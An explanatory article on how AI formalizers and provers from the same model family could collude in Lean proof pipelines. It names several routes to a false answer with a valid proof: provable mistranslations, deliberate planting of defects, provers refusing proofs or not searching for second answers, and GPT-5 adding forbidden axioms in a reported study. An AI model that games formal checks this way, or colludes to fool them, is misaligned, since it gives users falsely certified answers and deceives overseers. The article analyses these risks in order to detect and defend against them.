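# Collusion between AI formalizers and AI provers from the same model family

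## What do the formalizer and the prover each do?

An AI system can back its answers with proofs that a computer checks. In the usual arrangement, one AI, the formalizer, translates a question from ordinary language into a formal statement. Another AI, the prover, searches for a formal proof of that statement. A small program then checks the proof, but not the translation. If the formal statement differs in meaning from the question, a wrong answer can come with a valid proof. The formalizer and prover collude if they work together to produce this result. Collusion is a particular worry when both belong to the same model family, meaning that they share weights, a base model or much of their developer's training.

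Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave the checking to software called a proof assistant. Mathematicians most often use Lean, whose kernel does the checking. Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can pack, took some 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. Hales calls this autoformalization, a word that covers both translating the theorem and writing the proof. The two jobs need separate names because the kernel checks the proof but not the translation.

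### One question from start to finish

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the full pipeline and gives a simple word problem as an example. Some children share 12 candies, and each child gets 4. How many children are there?

A language model working in ordinary language proposes candidate answers, say 3, 5 and 6. The formalizer uses the question and one candidate to write a Lean statement asserting that the candidate is the answer. For 3, a faithful statement (one that keeps the question's meaning) comes down to `3 * 4 = 12`. Lean first checks that the statement is well formed, with a placeholder for the proof. The prover then writes a proof, and the kernel checks it against the statement. Faithful statements for 5 and 6 are false, so they have no proof, and the system returns 3.

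If the formalizer drops the condition that each child gets 4, the formal statement requires only that the number divide 12. The statements for 3 and 6 become `3 ∣ 12` and `6 ∣ 12`. Both compile, and both have short proofs because 12 is 3 times 4 and also 6 times 2. Candidate 5 still fails, so the check rejects some wrong answers and appears to work. The new statement is a misformalization, a formal statement that compiles but does not mean what the question meant. If the system returns 6, that is an accepted false answer, a wrong answer to the original question with a valid proof of a misformalized statement.

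The prover can affect which of the two numbers is returned. In older designs, the prover attempts each candidate separately. Lin, Zhang and colleagues instead give their prover a statement with an empty slot and all the candidates at once, and the prover selects which to prove. Given the loose candy statement, it could prove 3, 6, or both.

The researchers test for this by checking whether Lean accepts two answers to a question that has only one. If it does, the formal statement must be wrong. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as formalizer, the test caught wrong statements for 1.8% of 626 textbook and competition problems. With three smaller open-weight formalizers, it caught 5.4% of the statements. Only 46% of their statements had any accepted answer, so about 12% of the statements that got a proof were demonstrably unfaithful. These figures are lower bounds, because the test misses bad statements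 for which Lean accepts only a single wrong answer. They also don't measure how often false answers would be accepted in normal use, since the researchers supplied wrong candidates on purpose. Still, they show that ordinary formalizers, not suspected of collusion, produce loose and provable statements fairly often.

### What the kernel guarantees

The arrangement is attractive because it requires so little trust in the prover. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people could demand proofs even from AI systems they cannot understand, because checking a proof takes little work and the result does not depend on whether the AI that wrote it is aligned. If the proof passes the check, the statement holds, even if the prover is hostile or reasoned badly and got lucky.

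*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* connects this to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, however hard it was to find. A proof is such a certificate. The proposal also discards the proof after checking it, so only one bit leaves the machine, proved or not proved. A hostile AI then has almost no room to persuade or manipulate whoever reads the output.

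But that design starts from a theorem that is already formally specified, and most questions people want answered are not. The kernel removes the need to trust the prover, but if an AI writes the formal statement, the formalizer has to be trusted instead. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's official manual, The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof "but not whether it is the intended statement". *AIProver* (2026) describes a system for formalizing research mathematics in which Lean mechanically certifies that the code type-checks and the proof is valid, while a separate judge has to decide whether the formal theorem states exactly the original one, with no assumption added and no condition dropped.

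Even the kernel has needed repair. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd N with 3N+1 always leads to 1. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel, and Paulson (2026) recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too. He adds that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error of this sort that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

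Lean's developers have responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, all of which a user can run on the same proof. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's own code but not in the compiler beneath it. (Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the consistency proof, under heavy human supervision.) Kernel errors therefore seem to be a small and shrinking part of the risk. Adding kernels doesn't help with the candy problem, however, because `6 ∣ 12` is true.

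### A statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers: no three of them satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave an example of how a translation of it can go wrong, on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His Lean statement ranges over all natural numbers a, b, c and n, and asserts that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. It looks right. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, and the statement is false. A faithful version has to exclude zero:

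```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The faulty version compiles, but Buzzard points out that a *proof* of it never will, so the mistake can't get through in his setting, where an author claims to have proved the theorem. The same mistake is more dangerous in a system that answers questions. If a user asks whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true and the prover tries both the statement and its negation, it will find a one-line proof of the negation. The kernel will rightly accept that proof, and the system will report that the theorem is false, even if neither AI has bad intentions.

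A Lean expert would catch this slip at a glance, but other statements are much harder to read. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main mathematical library. The company Axiom announced that it had formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the relevant definitions take up around 5,600 lines in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He writes that the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

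The reasoning behind that remark is presumably that a random slip in formalizing a deep theorem tends to produce a false statement, which nobody can prove. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this, reporting that human reviewers found over 80% of a sample of unsolved problems in an earlier dataset to be wrongly formalized. A bad translation often just leaves the prover stuck. But inferring from a proof that the statement was formalized correctly depends on the assumption that slips are unrelated to what the prover can prove. If a formalizer leaned toward provable errors, for whatever reason, a successful proof would be almost no evidence of a correct formalization.

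It therefore matters who writes the statement, regardless of how many mistakes they make. One Lean user says in an online comment that they write top-level theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors are their own and hopefully random, rather than chosen by an adversary.

### Trusted and untrusted models

A trusted model is one that its overseers judge very unlikely to scheme (work covertly against them), usually because it is too weak to do so. An untrusted model is capable enough that they cannot rule scheming out. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* set out this distinction in AI control research. "Untrusted" describes what the overseers know about a model, so even a well-behaved model can be untrusted.

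The kernel lets people use an untrusted prover. It is harder to say whether they can also use an untrusted formalizer, but they may have little choice, because translating advanced mathematics correctly takes a capable model.

### What "same family" can mean

The formalizer and the prover are most closely related when one set of weights fills both roles under different instructions. They are less closely related when developers fine-tuned them separately from a common base. Distillation, in which one model trains on another's output, creates a weaker relation and can link models from different companies. The weakest relation is between models that come from the same developer, which may share training data and methods without sharing weights.

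Real systems mix these. The Goedel project of Lin, Tang and colleagues trained both a formalizer and a prover. The prover starts from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and first learned from proofs written by DeepSeek's prover. The formalizer first trained on 50,000 statements written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the page for a re-uploaded copy of the formalizer, *Goedel Formalizer V2 32B*, lists Qwen3-32B as its base model, which is also the base of the larger prover. So the two share a base model, but each also trained on the output of a different company's model.

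Research on subliminal learning offers some evidence on whether the degree of relation between models makes a measurable difference. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a hidden preference, say for owls, writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model that trains on those numbers picks up the preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using the small language models Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

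| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither of these, though still the same training corpus | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

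Every row is well above chance. The big drop comes right after "same model", and after that the ordering is less clear. Among the OLMo models, a shared corpus had a somewhat larger effect than shared initial weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) likewise finds that the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, and weak but present when they do not.

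These results concern animal preferences passing through training data, which is very different from two models agreeing on a bad translation, so they don't estimate that risk. They do suggest that models can be related to different degrees, and that models from different companies can still be related. Mixed pairs are already common. For example, Lin, Zhang and colleagues used an OpenAI formalizer with provers built on other developers' models. But there seems to be no published experiment comparing how many false answers get through with same-family pairs and with mixed pairs.

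### Three routes to the same false answer

If the candy system returns 6, the record will contain a loose statement and a valid proof, and it will look the same whichever of three different things went wrong.

The two systems might collude deliberately, acting together toward a result that their overseers do not want. The formalizer drops the condition *in order to* make 6 provable, and the prover, which could have proved 3, proves 6. They can do this without exchanging messages if each can predict what the other will do, which is called tacit coordination. Deliberate collusion requires models that can plan in this way and share some aim.

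Training can also lead the formalizer and prover to work together without planning to. If a developer rewards the pair whenever a question ends in an accepted proof, the reward favours a formalizer that drops conditions and a prover that exploits the omissions, because looser statements are easier to prove. Lin, Zhang and colleagues describe a one-sided version that already occurs. A prover asked to find all real x with x² = 4 can fill in the answer as "the set of x such that x² = 4". Lean accepts this even though it doesn't solve the problem, and provers exploit the shortcut during reinforcement learning. Using a prover from another company would not remove the incentive if the joint reward remained.

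The two systems may instead make the same mistake. The formalizer might overlook "each gets 4" when translating the question, and the prover might overlook it when working out an answer, so the wrong answer fits the wrong statement. This is called correlated error, which means that two systems fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Two systems that each misread one question in 20 will both misread the same question about once in 400 if their errors are independent, but once in 20 if they always misread the same questions.

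## When does a false answer need both of them?

A careless translation and a competent prover are enough for the candy system to return 6, even if neither AI intends to deceive. To see what collusion would add, suppose that the formalizer and the prover are each either honest or dishonest. An honest one does its own job as well as it can, though it may make mistakes, while a dishonest one tries to get a false answer past the kernel.

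| Formalizer | Prover | How a false answer can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | The formalizer makes a mistake, and the mistaken statement happens to be provable |
| Dishonest | Honest | The formalizer plants a provable mistake, and the prover proves it without raising an alarm |
| Honest | Dishonest | If the statement is faithful, it can't. If the formalizer slips, the prover can choose the wrong answer |
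| Dishonest | Dishonest | The formalizer can also plant mistakes that an honest prover would report, or could not use |

A dishonest formalizer can often get a false answer accepted even when the prover is honest, whereas a dishonest prover can do very little if the formal statement is faithful.

### Goldbach's conjecture, proved with 3 and 3

An honest prover will prove the formal statement it receives, even if that statement doesn't mean what the user asked. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows how small the defect can be with a deliberately misleading statement that looks like Goldbach's conjecture. This version of the conjecture says that every even number n from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes, p and q.

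A faithful Lean statement would require p + q = n. Karazoupis instead required a subtraction to equal zero, in effect p + q − n = 0. The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0 and the condition requires only that p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for every even number from 6 up.

The proof supplies 3 and 3 each time. It adds no axioms and leaves no gaps, and it passed all six kernel checks in the online tool Comparator Live, as it should have, because the formal statement is true. Karazoupis then used ordinary arithmetic to compare the sum of these two primes with 999,998 even numbers, and it matched only 6.

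Goldbach's conjecture may well be true, so the system accepted a bogus proof here rather than a false answer. But a small change to the problem can produce a false answer. If a user asks for two odd primes that add up to 20, and the formalizer uses the same subtraction, the system can return 3 and 3 with a valid proof.

Karazoupis wrote the statement and the proof together, so the experiment doesn't measure how often AI systems do this. But a prover could find the proof without inside knowledge, because 3 is the smallest odd prime and any prover looking for a suitable p and q would probably try it early. A dishonest formalizer could therefore plant this defect and rely on an honest prover to find the proof.

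It could also pass the defect off as an accident. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems with a lot of overlap. The checkers gave 796 warnings about subtraction that might stop at zero. Many of those will be false alarms, but the trap is clearly a common one. (The same checkers make it a poor choice for a formalizer that expects someone to run them.)

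Honest provers have already proved flawed statements outside staged examples. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Problem 124 in the online catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed the weakness until the trivial proof turned up. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the Google DeepMind collection that the statement came from, gives a milder account, in which the statement contained an unintended extra assumption but Aristotle's proof didn't rely on it.

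### What a dishonest prover can do alone

Now suppose the formalizer translates both candidates correctly. The statement for candidate 3 is `3 * 4 = 12`, and the one for candidate 6 is `6 * 4 = 12`. A dishonest prover can't make the system return 6, because the second statement has no proof. It can refuse to prove the first, which may be harmful because it leaves the system with no proved answer, but the system still doesn't accept a false one.

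This assumes that the kernel is sound and that the prover can't alter the statement. Provers do alter statements, apparently without malice. Lin and colleagues found that Kimina-Prover-Distill-1.7B, a small open prover, changed the statements it was supposed to prove so often that it validly proved only 8.1% of them in one test.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, shows what it takes to stop this. The prover works in one isolated environment, a second environment with a clean copy of Lean compiles the proof, and a third compares the result with the benchmark's own copy of the statement. The statement and every definition it depends on must match exactly, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. Checking tools can still differ slightly. The main tool accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 conjectures. A second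 tool rejected its solutions to five of these, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted its solutions to two others that the main tool had run out of resources to check.

The effect of a refusal also depends on what the system does next. In Lin and colleagues' pipeline, if eight attempts produce no proof, the system takes a majority vote among the answers that the first model proposed. A dishonest prover could refuse to prove a correct minority answer and so let a wrong one win the vote. The wrong answer would have no proof, so a user who can see which answers have proofs has some protection.

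The risk is higher if the system requests a new translation whenever a proof attempt fails. To take an invented number, suppose an honest formalizer accidentally writes a statement that suits the prover's false answer 5% of the time, independently on each try. A prover that refuses to prove any other statement has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ chance, about 40%, of receiving a suitable one within ten tries, without ever influencing the formalizer.

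### What a dishonest partner adds

If an honest prover will prove most statements with planted mistakes anyway, a dishonest formalizer gains only a few things from a dishonest partner. One is that the partner won't report the mistakes. A capable prover might notice that a statement doesn't match the question, and if it were honest, it would say so.

Models can notice misformalizations when someone asks them to. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 statements that people formalized by hand and then reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audited these in three rounds, using a prompt written to find misformalizations, and still found mistakes in 11. For another seven, they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

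A prover isn't usually instructed to look for defects in the formal statement. It may not even see the original question, in which case the most it can notice is that the proof is suspiciously easy. Models that do look can still miss a defect. Lin and colleagues gave two AI judges 225 statements for which Lean had accepted two different answers, even though the original question had only one. Both judges called 187 of the statements unfaithful, but both called 17 of them faithful. They reversed those 17 verdicts only after being told that Lean had accepted two answers.

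How much a prover's silence helps a false answer get through depends on what an honest prover would have reported and whether anyone would have acted on it. If an honest prover would report nine out of ten planted mistakes, and the system discards every reported statement, then a prover that stays silent makes each planted mistake ten times as likely to get through. If the system records only "proved" or "not proved", silence adds nothing, because the system has no way to record an honest prover's doubts.

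A dishonest prover can also spoil tests by not trying. The two-answer test, for example, works only if the prover looks for a second proof. Lin and colleagues had not trained Leanstral 1.5 to prove two answers at once, and it exposed 1.9% of the statements, while their own far smaller prover exposed 2.7%. A prover that wanted to protect the loose candy statement would prove the answer 6 and not look for another. Anyone who uses the two-answer test against collusion should therefore run it with a different prover.

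A colluding prover also gives the formalizer a wider choice of mistakes to plant. Some planted mistakes can fail by chance when the prover is honest. For example, the loose candy statement makes both 3 and 6 provable, so an honest prover that happens to try 3 first returns the right answer. A formalizer that can count on its partner to choose 6 can use such a statement anyway. Because the right answer is still provable, the statement looks more correct to anyone who tests it with that answer.

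The formalizer could go further and write a statement for which the false answer has only a long, obscure proof. An honest prover would give up looking for the proof, and so would a reviewer checking whether the statement is too easy, but the colluding prover would know how to find it. This is hypothetical and would be difficult for both systems, because the formalizer would need to know what its partner can prove and others can't, and the partner would need to recognise the statement's purpose.

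### Does a proof show that the statement is right?

In a Xena post about the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard argues that a proof is strong evidence that the statement was translated correctly. His argument relies on most mistranslations being unprovable. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the prover succeeds with correct translations and how often it succeeds with mistranslations.

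Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of the formalizer's statements are faithful and the prover proves 70% of those, or 56% of all statements. If it also proves 10% of the misformalizations, or 2% of all statements, then about 97% of the proved statements are faithful (0.56/0.58). If it instead proves 90% of the misformalizations, or 18% of all statements, that share drops to about 76% (0.56/0.74).

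In the second case, the proof slightly lowers the chance that the statement is faithful, which was 80% before the prover tried it. The effect of a proof depends on the ratio between the prover's success rates on faithful statements and on misformalizations. If the prover succeeds on 70% of faithful statements and 10% of misformalizations, a proof multiplies the odds of faithfulness by seven, from 4 to 1 to 28 to 1. If it succeeds on 70% of both, a proof leaves the odds unchanged.

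Small errors in formalizing the same theorem can make it either unprovable or trivial to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) reaches its maximum somewhere in the set. If the formalizer omits the condition that the set isn't empty, the statement is false and nobody can prove it. If it puts the quantifiers in the wrong order, the statement becomes the claim that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y. *The Faithfulness Gap* argues that provable errors are the ones to expect in practice, because they remain provable.

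Published counts of real mistakes don't agree on which kind is more common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 flawed statements, and neither proved any of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. But the researchers had picked statements that a program had already certified as defective, and all 20 were unprovable. The Goedel project found that most of a sample of unsolved problems had bad translations, but this finding has a similar bias, because anyone who searches among statements without proofs will mostly find the mistakes that prevent proofs.

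Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, avoided this by going through all 488 problems in miniF2F, a standard benchmark of competition mathematics. They found 16 unprovable statements and 169 that were easier than the original problem, 81 of them "excessively simplified". Goedel-V2, the strongest prover they tested, proved 73 of those 81 (90%). When they replaced the 81 with corrected versions, it proved 55 (68%). These rates are close to the 90% and 70% in the pessimistic calculation above. However, people wrote the miniF2F statements, and some of the simplifications look as if they were made for convenience rather than by mistake, so an AI formalizer could well make a different mix of mistakes.

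An audit in *Formal Conjectures* falls between these cases. Of 100 statements, 14 were unfaithful. Four of these were unprovable, three were weaker than intended, and seven had shifted in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Suppose a prover proves none of the four, all of the three and the usual 70% of the seven. It would then prove about 56% of the misformalizations, and a proof would raise the chance of faithfulness only from 80% to about 83%. The sample is very small, but it gives little support to the idea that most accidental errors make a statement unprovable. That idea is more plausible for a theorem like the classification, where a slip anywhere in thousands of lines of definitions could make the statement false.

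The argument also gets weaker as the question gets harder, because the prover succeeds less often with faithful statements. If it proves only 1% of those and still 10% of misformalizations, the chance that a proved statement is faithful is 0.008/0.028, about 29%. The Google DeepMind collection, which includes many unsolved problems, fits this pattern. Its maintainers regularly run provers on the statements, and people who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mainly find misformalizations. In *OEIS Open*, however, a person reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier Google DeepMind system had settled and found no misformalizations. Adamczewski thinks the risk is relatively low there because the conjectures involve little more than whole numbers and simple operations, though he still expects misformalized conjectures to be easier to settle than faithful ones.

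Yes-or-no questions remove much of the remaining protection, because the prover can also disprove a false statement, as with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zero. The risk then depends on how many misformalizations the prover can either prove or disprove, which could be close to 90% even if it can prove only 10% of them.

Systems that test several candidate answers face a further complication because most of the claims they ask the formalizer to translate are false. The formalizer may turn a false claim into a true formal statement, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls silent correction. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that formalizes students' proofs step by step, reports that experts judged the formalizations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). Often the student's error kept the Lean code from compiling,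 and the system fixed the error so that it would compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Lin and colleagues looked for a similar effect by formalizing each problem once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and found no clear difference. Perhaps this is because a wrong number compiles as easily as a right one, while a confused proof step often doesn't compile.

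All of these figures describe accidental mistakes. A dishonest formalizer would choose mistakes that are provable, so the success rate on misformalizations would rise to 90% or more, however rarely accidental errors are provable. Training that rewards the formalizer whenever a proof succeeds also tends to raise this rate, even without any intent to deceive. If the prover is dishonest too, it can also lower the success rate on faithful statements. If it refuses to prove half of the faithful statements it could have proved, but still proves 90% of misformalizations, the chance that a proved statement is faithful falls from 76% to 0.28/0.46, or about 61%.

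A pair trying to avoid detection would cheat on only some questions. If it cheated on one in a thousand, the overall figure would stay at about 97%, and tests on ordinary problems would probably miss the difference. But on the question where it cheated, the proof would be no evidence that the statement was faithful.

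## What happened when one model filled both roles?

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave both roles to the same model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025. Each model translated 303 logic problems into Lean and tried to prove the resulting statements. In some runs the model wrote the statement and proof in one pass, and in others it wrote them in two separate stages, statement first.

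FOLIO, a benchmark of short English stories, supplied 203 of the problems. Each story is a list of premises, and the model has to decide whether they make a conclusion true, false or uncertain. The other 100 came from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that take three to five steps of reasoning.

Lean's library defines whole numbers and primes, but it has no definition of a nice cat. For problems like these the formalizer has to invent its own terms and write each premise as an axiom, a statement that Lean takes for granted. In one example from the researchers' prompts, the cat is blue, anyone blue is nice, and the conclusion is that the cat is nice. The Lean version comes down to three lines:

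```
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x, Blue x → Nice x
theorem goal : Nice Cat := R1 Cat T1
```

The kernel can't check whether the axioms came from the story. Without the story's premise that blue things are nice, a model could still get a proof by adding `axiom T2 : Nice Cat`, which assumes the conclusion.

### What counts as gaming

Kim and colleagues sort the possible errors into four groups:

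- Mistranslation changes what a premise means, for example by swapping "all" and "some" or reversing an implication.
- Fabrication adds an axiom that the premises don't contain. In the extreme case, the added axiom is the conclusion itself.
- Omission leaves out a premise, or a condition within one, as when the candy formalizer dropped "each child gets 4".
- Contradiction gives Lean axioms that conflict with each other, and from a contradiction any statement follows.

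They call an error *formalization gaming* if it lets a proof compile that would have failed under a faithful formalization. A reversed implication, for example, counts as gaming if it lets a proof through, even by accident, but not if it leaves the prover stuck. This definition avoids guessing what the model intended, but it also means that a count of gaming cases doesn't distinguish accidental errors from deliberate ones. Gaming can also lead to a correct answer, because a model can reach the right answer from a formal statement that misrepresents the question.

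### One pass, with and without pressure

The one-pass runs had three conditions. In the baseline condition, the model chose its own answer after seeing three worked examples, one of which ended in "Uncertain" because nothing could be proved. In the directed condition, the researchers told the model which answer to prove, running each problem once for true and once for false, and the model could report failure. In the nudged condition, the researchers warned the model that the problem was hard and that a literal translation might not be enough, and they removed the example of reporting failure. This condition otherwise matched the directed one. The researchers ran every condition three times, and when code didn't compile, the model could revise it using Lean's error messages.

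The researchers looked for three warning signs. The first was a compiled proof of a wrong definite answer (true or false, rather than uncertain). The second was the model proving both true and false for the same problem, since a faithful translation of consistent premises allows at most one. The third, which applied only to the two-stage runs, was the second stage changing what the first had written. A third model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then judged whether the flagged formalizations were faithful.

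GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 showed no sign of systematic gaming when each wrote both the formalization and the proof in one pass. In the baseline condition, they gave up on 27–43% of problems and answered "Uncertain". Their definite answers were right 94–98% of the time. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. Few problems had proofs in both directions. After the researchers removed faulty FOLIO problems, GPT-5 had four of these in the nudge condition and none in the directed condition, and DeepSeek-R1 had none in either. Multi-LogiEval had 3 to 11 per model and condition, but many of these came from ambiguous questions and muddled negations.

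The nudge may have had a small effect, but the samples are too small to be sure. Opus 4.5 classified 17 of 49 wrong answers (35%) in the nudged condition as resting on unfaithful formalizations, compared with 12 of 75 (16%) across the other two conditions. The most common fault was adding common-sense knowledge that the premises didn't state.

Opus 4.5 rated the formalization as faithful for the other 95 of these 124 wrong answers. That shouldn't be possible, because if the axioms and the theorem mean what the English meant, and the kernel accepts the proof, then the answer is right. Each of those 95 cases must involve a wrong official answer in the benchmark, an ambiguous or contradictory story, a mistaken verdict from the judge, or a mismatch between what the model proved and what it reported.

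Some of the models' apparent errors were probably right answers, because some of the official answers were wrong. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, audited the part of FOLIO that Kim and colleagues used and corrected 17 of its answer labels (8.4%). Kim and colleagues had excluded only one problem for a wrong label, plus seven for contradictory premises. One-pass work may therefore have been more reliable than the published precision suggests.

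However, the judge missed some errors. In one baseline problem the conclusion concerned "a design by Max", and DeepSeek-R1 formalized this as a design that Max *adores*. In its reasoning trace, the model mentioned the reinterpretation and settled on "Uncertain", but it then returned "True". The official answer was "False", and the judge didn't flag the changed meaning. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six missed errors and some false alarms. Even that check is shaky, because for FOLIO they used the benchmark's own logical formulas as the reference, and Brunello and colleagues found mistakes in 42.5% of those.

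### Two stages, and a lock that didn't hold

Wrong answers became much more common in the two-stage runs, where the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. A second call to the same model then received this formalization and had to supply the proof without changing anything else.

| Model and benchmark | Precision of definite answers, baseline | Precision, two stages | Wrong definite answers, baseline | Wrong definite answers, two stages |
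|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, FOLIO | 93.8% | 70.5% | 21 | 111 |
| GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | 98.2% | 90.9% | 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | 93.9% | 78.2% | 20 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Multi-LogiEval | 96.7% | 82.8% | 7 | 39 |

On FOLIO, most of the increase came from problems whose official answer was "Uncertain". Over three runs combined, GPT-5 gave these problems a definite answer with a compiled proof 90 times, up from 13, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 55 times, up from 12.

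The two models went wrong in different places. GPT-5 added axioms during the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, although the prompt prohibited this. Opus 4.5 classified 105 of these additions. The new axiom was the conclusion itself in 59, common-sense knowledge in 17, and baseless in 13, and it created a contradiction in 12. GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort rather than as part of a plan. On 73 of the 88 affected problems, it added them in some runs but not in others, and the runs with additions had taken more attempts (2.06 on average, against 1.31 for runs without them). The additions are easy to catch, because comparing the two stages' code shows every added line.

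DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in the second stage only twice. Its errors were already in the translation, so it did not need to add anything in the second stage, and comparing the two stages does not reveal them.

The fall in precision combines the effect of separating the two roles with the effect of often requiring an impossible proof, so the table doesn't show that separation itself is harmful. The second stage's instructions required a valid proof of a fixed theorem, and the only worked example was a success. But the conclusion is false or uncertain in 131 of the 203 FOLIO problems, and in those cases a faithful theorem has no proof. To prove a conclusion false, the model would have had to replace the theorem with its negation, which the instructions also ruled out. It could still answer "Uncertain", but everything else in the prompt favored a proof. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that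 their design may have induced some of the unfaithfulness.

The lock was also only an instruction, whereas newer systems enforce it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The system freezes the file up to and including the theorem, accepts only axioms on an approved list, and lets the prover prove either the theorem or its negation. In the paper's new benchmark, a separate agent writes each statement before the prover sees it, so the prover can't choose an easier one. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes a similar check that also forbids new imports, since these can hide redefinitions.

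Such a check would have rejected every axiom that GPT-5 added if its approved list had contained only the first stage's axioms. It would not have caught DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, which were in the file before it was frozen. *Turing Agent* (2026) gives the statement and the proof to separate agents because earlier evaluations had found agents changing what they were supposed to prove. But the agent that writes the statement also reviews whether it is faithful, so it can miss its own errors.

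### The Tokyo medals

One FOLIO problem, Case 177, shows both kinds of failure. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. A strict proof needs a rule linking the place to the event: if an event took place somewhere, whoever won the most medals there won the most at the event. The story doesn't include this rule, presumably because human readers don't need it.

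GPT-5 used separate predicates for the place and the event, translating the premise as `WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo` and the conclusion as `WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics`. In the second stage, it couldn't derive the conclusion from the premise, so it added the conclusion itself as an axiom, although it could have added a rule linking the two. The proof compiled, and GPT-5 then answered "Uncertain", acknowledging that the new axiom wasn't legitimate.

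DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion identically, as `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic`. It had written in its reasoning trace that reading the premise this way "would make the theorem trivial". The proof only had to repeat the axiom, and the model answered "True". Opus 4.5 didn't flag the formalization.

The official answer is "True", so DeepSeek-R1 scored a point even though its proof established nothing, and GPT-5 lost one because it admitted that its proof was bad. Ranking these systems by accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order. A system that relied only on the kernel's check would have accepted both proofs. GPT-5 expressed its doubts only in the final answer, and that step has its own problems. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) is about the gap between what a solver has verified and what the user is told.

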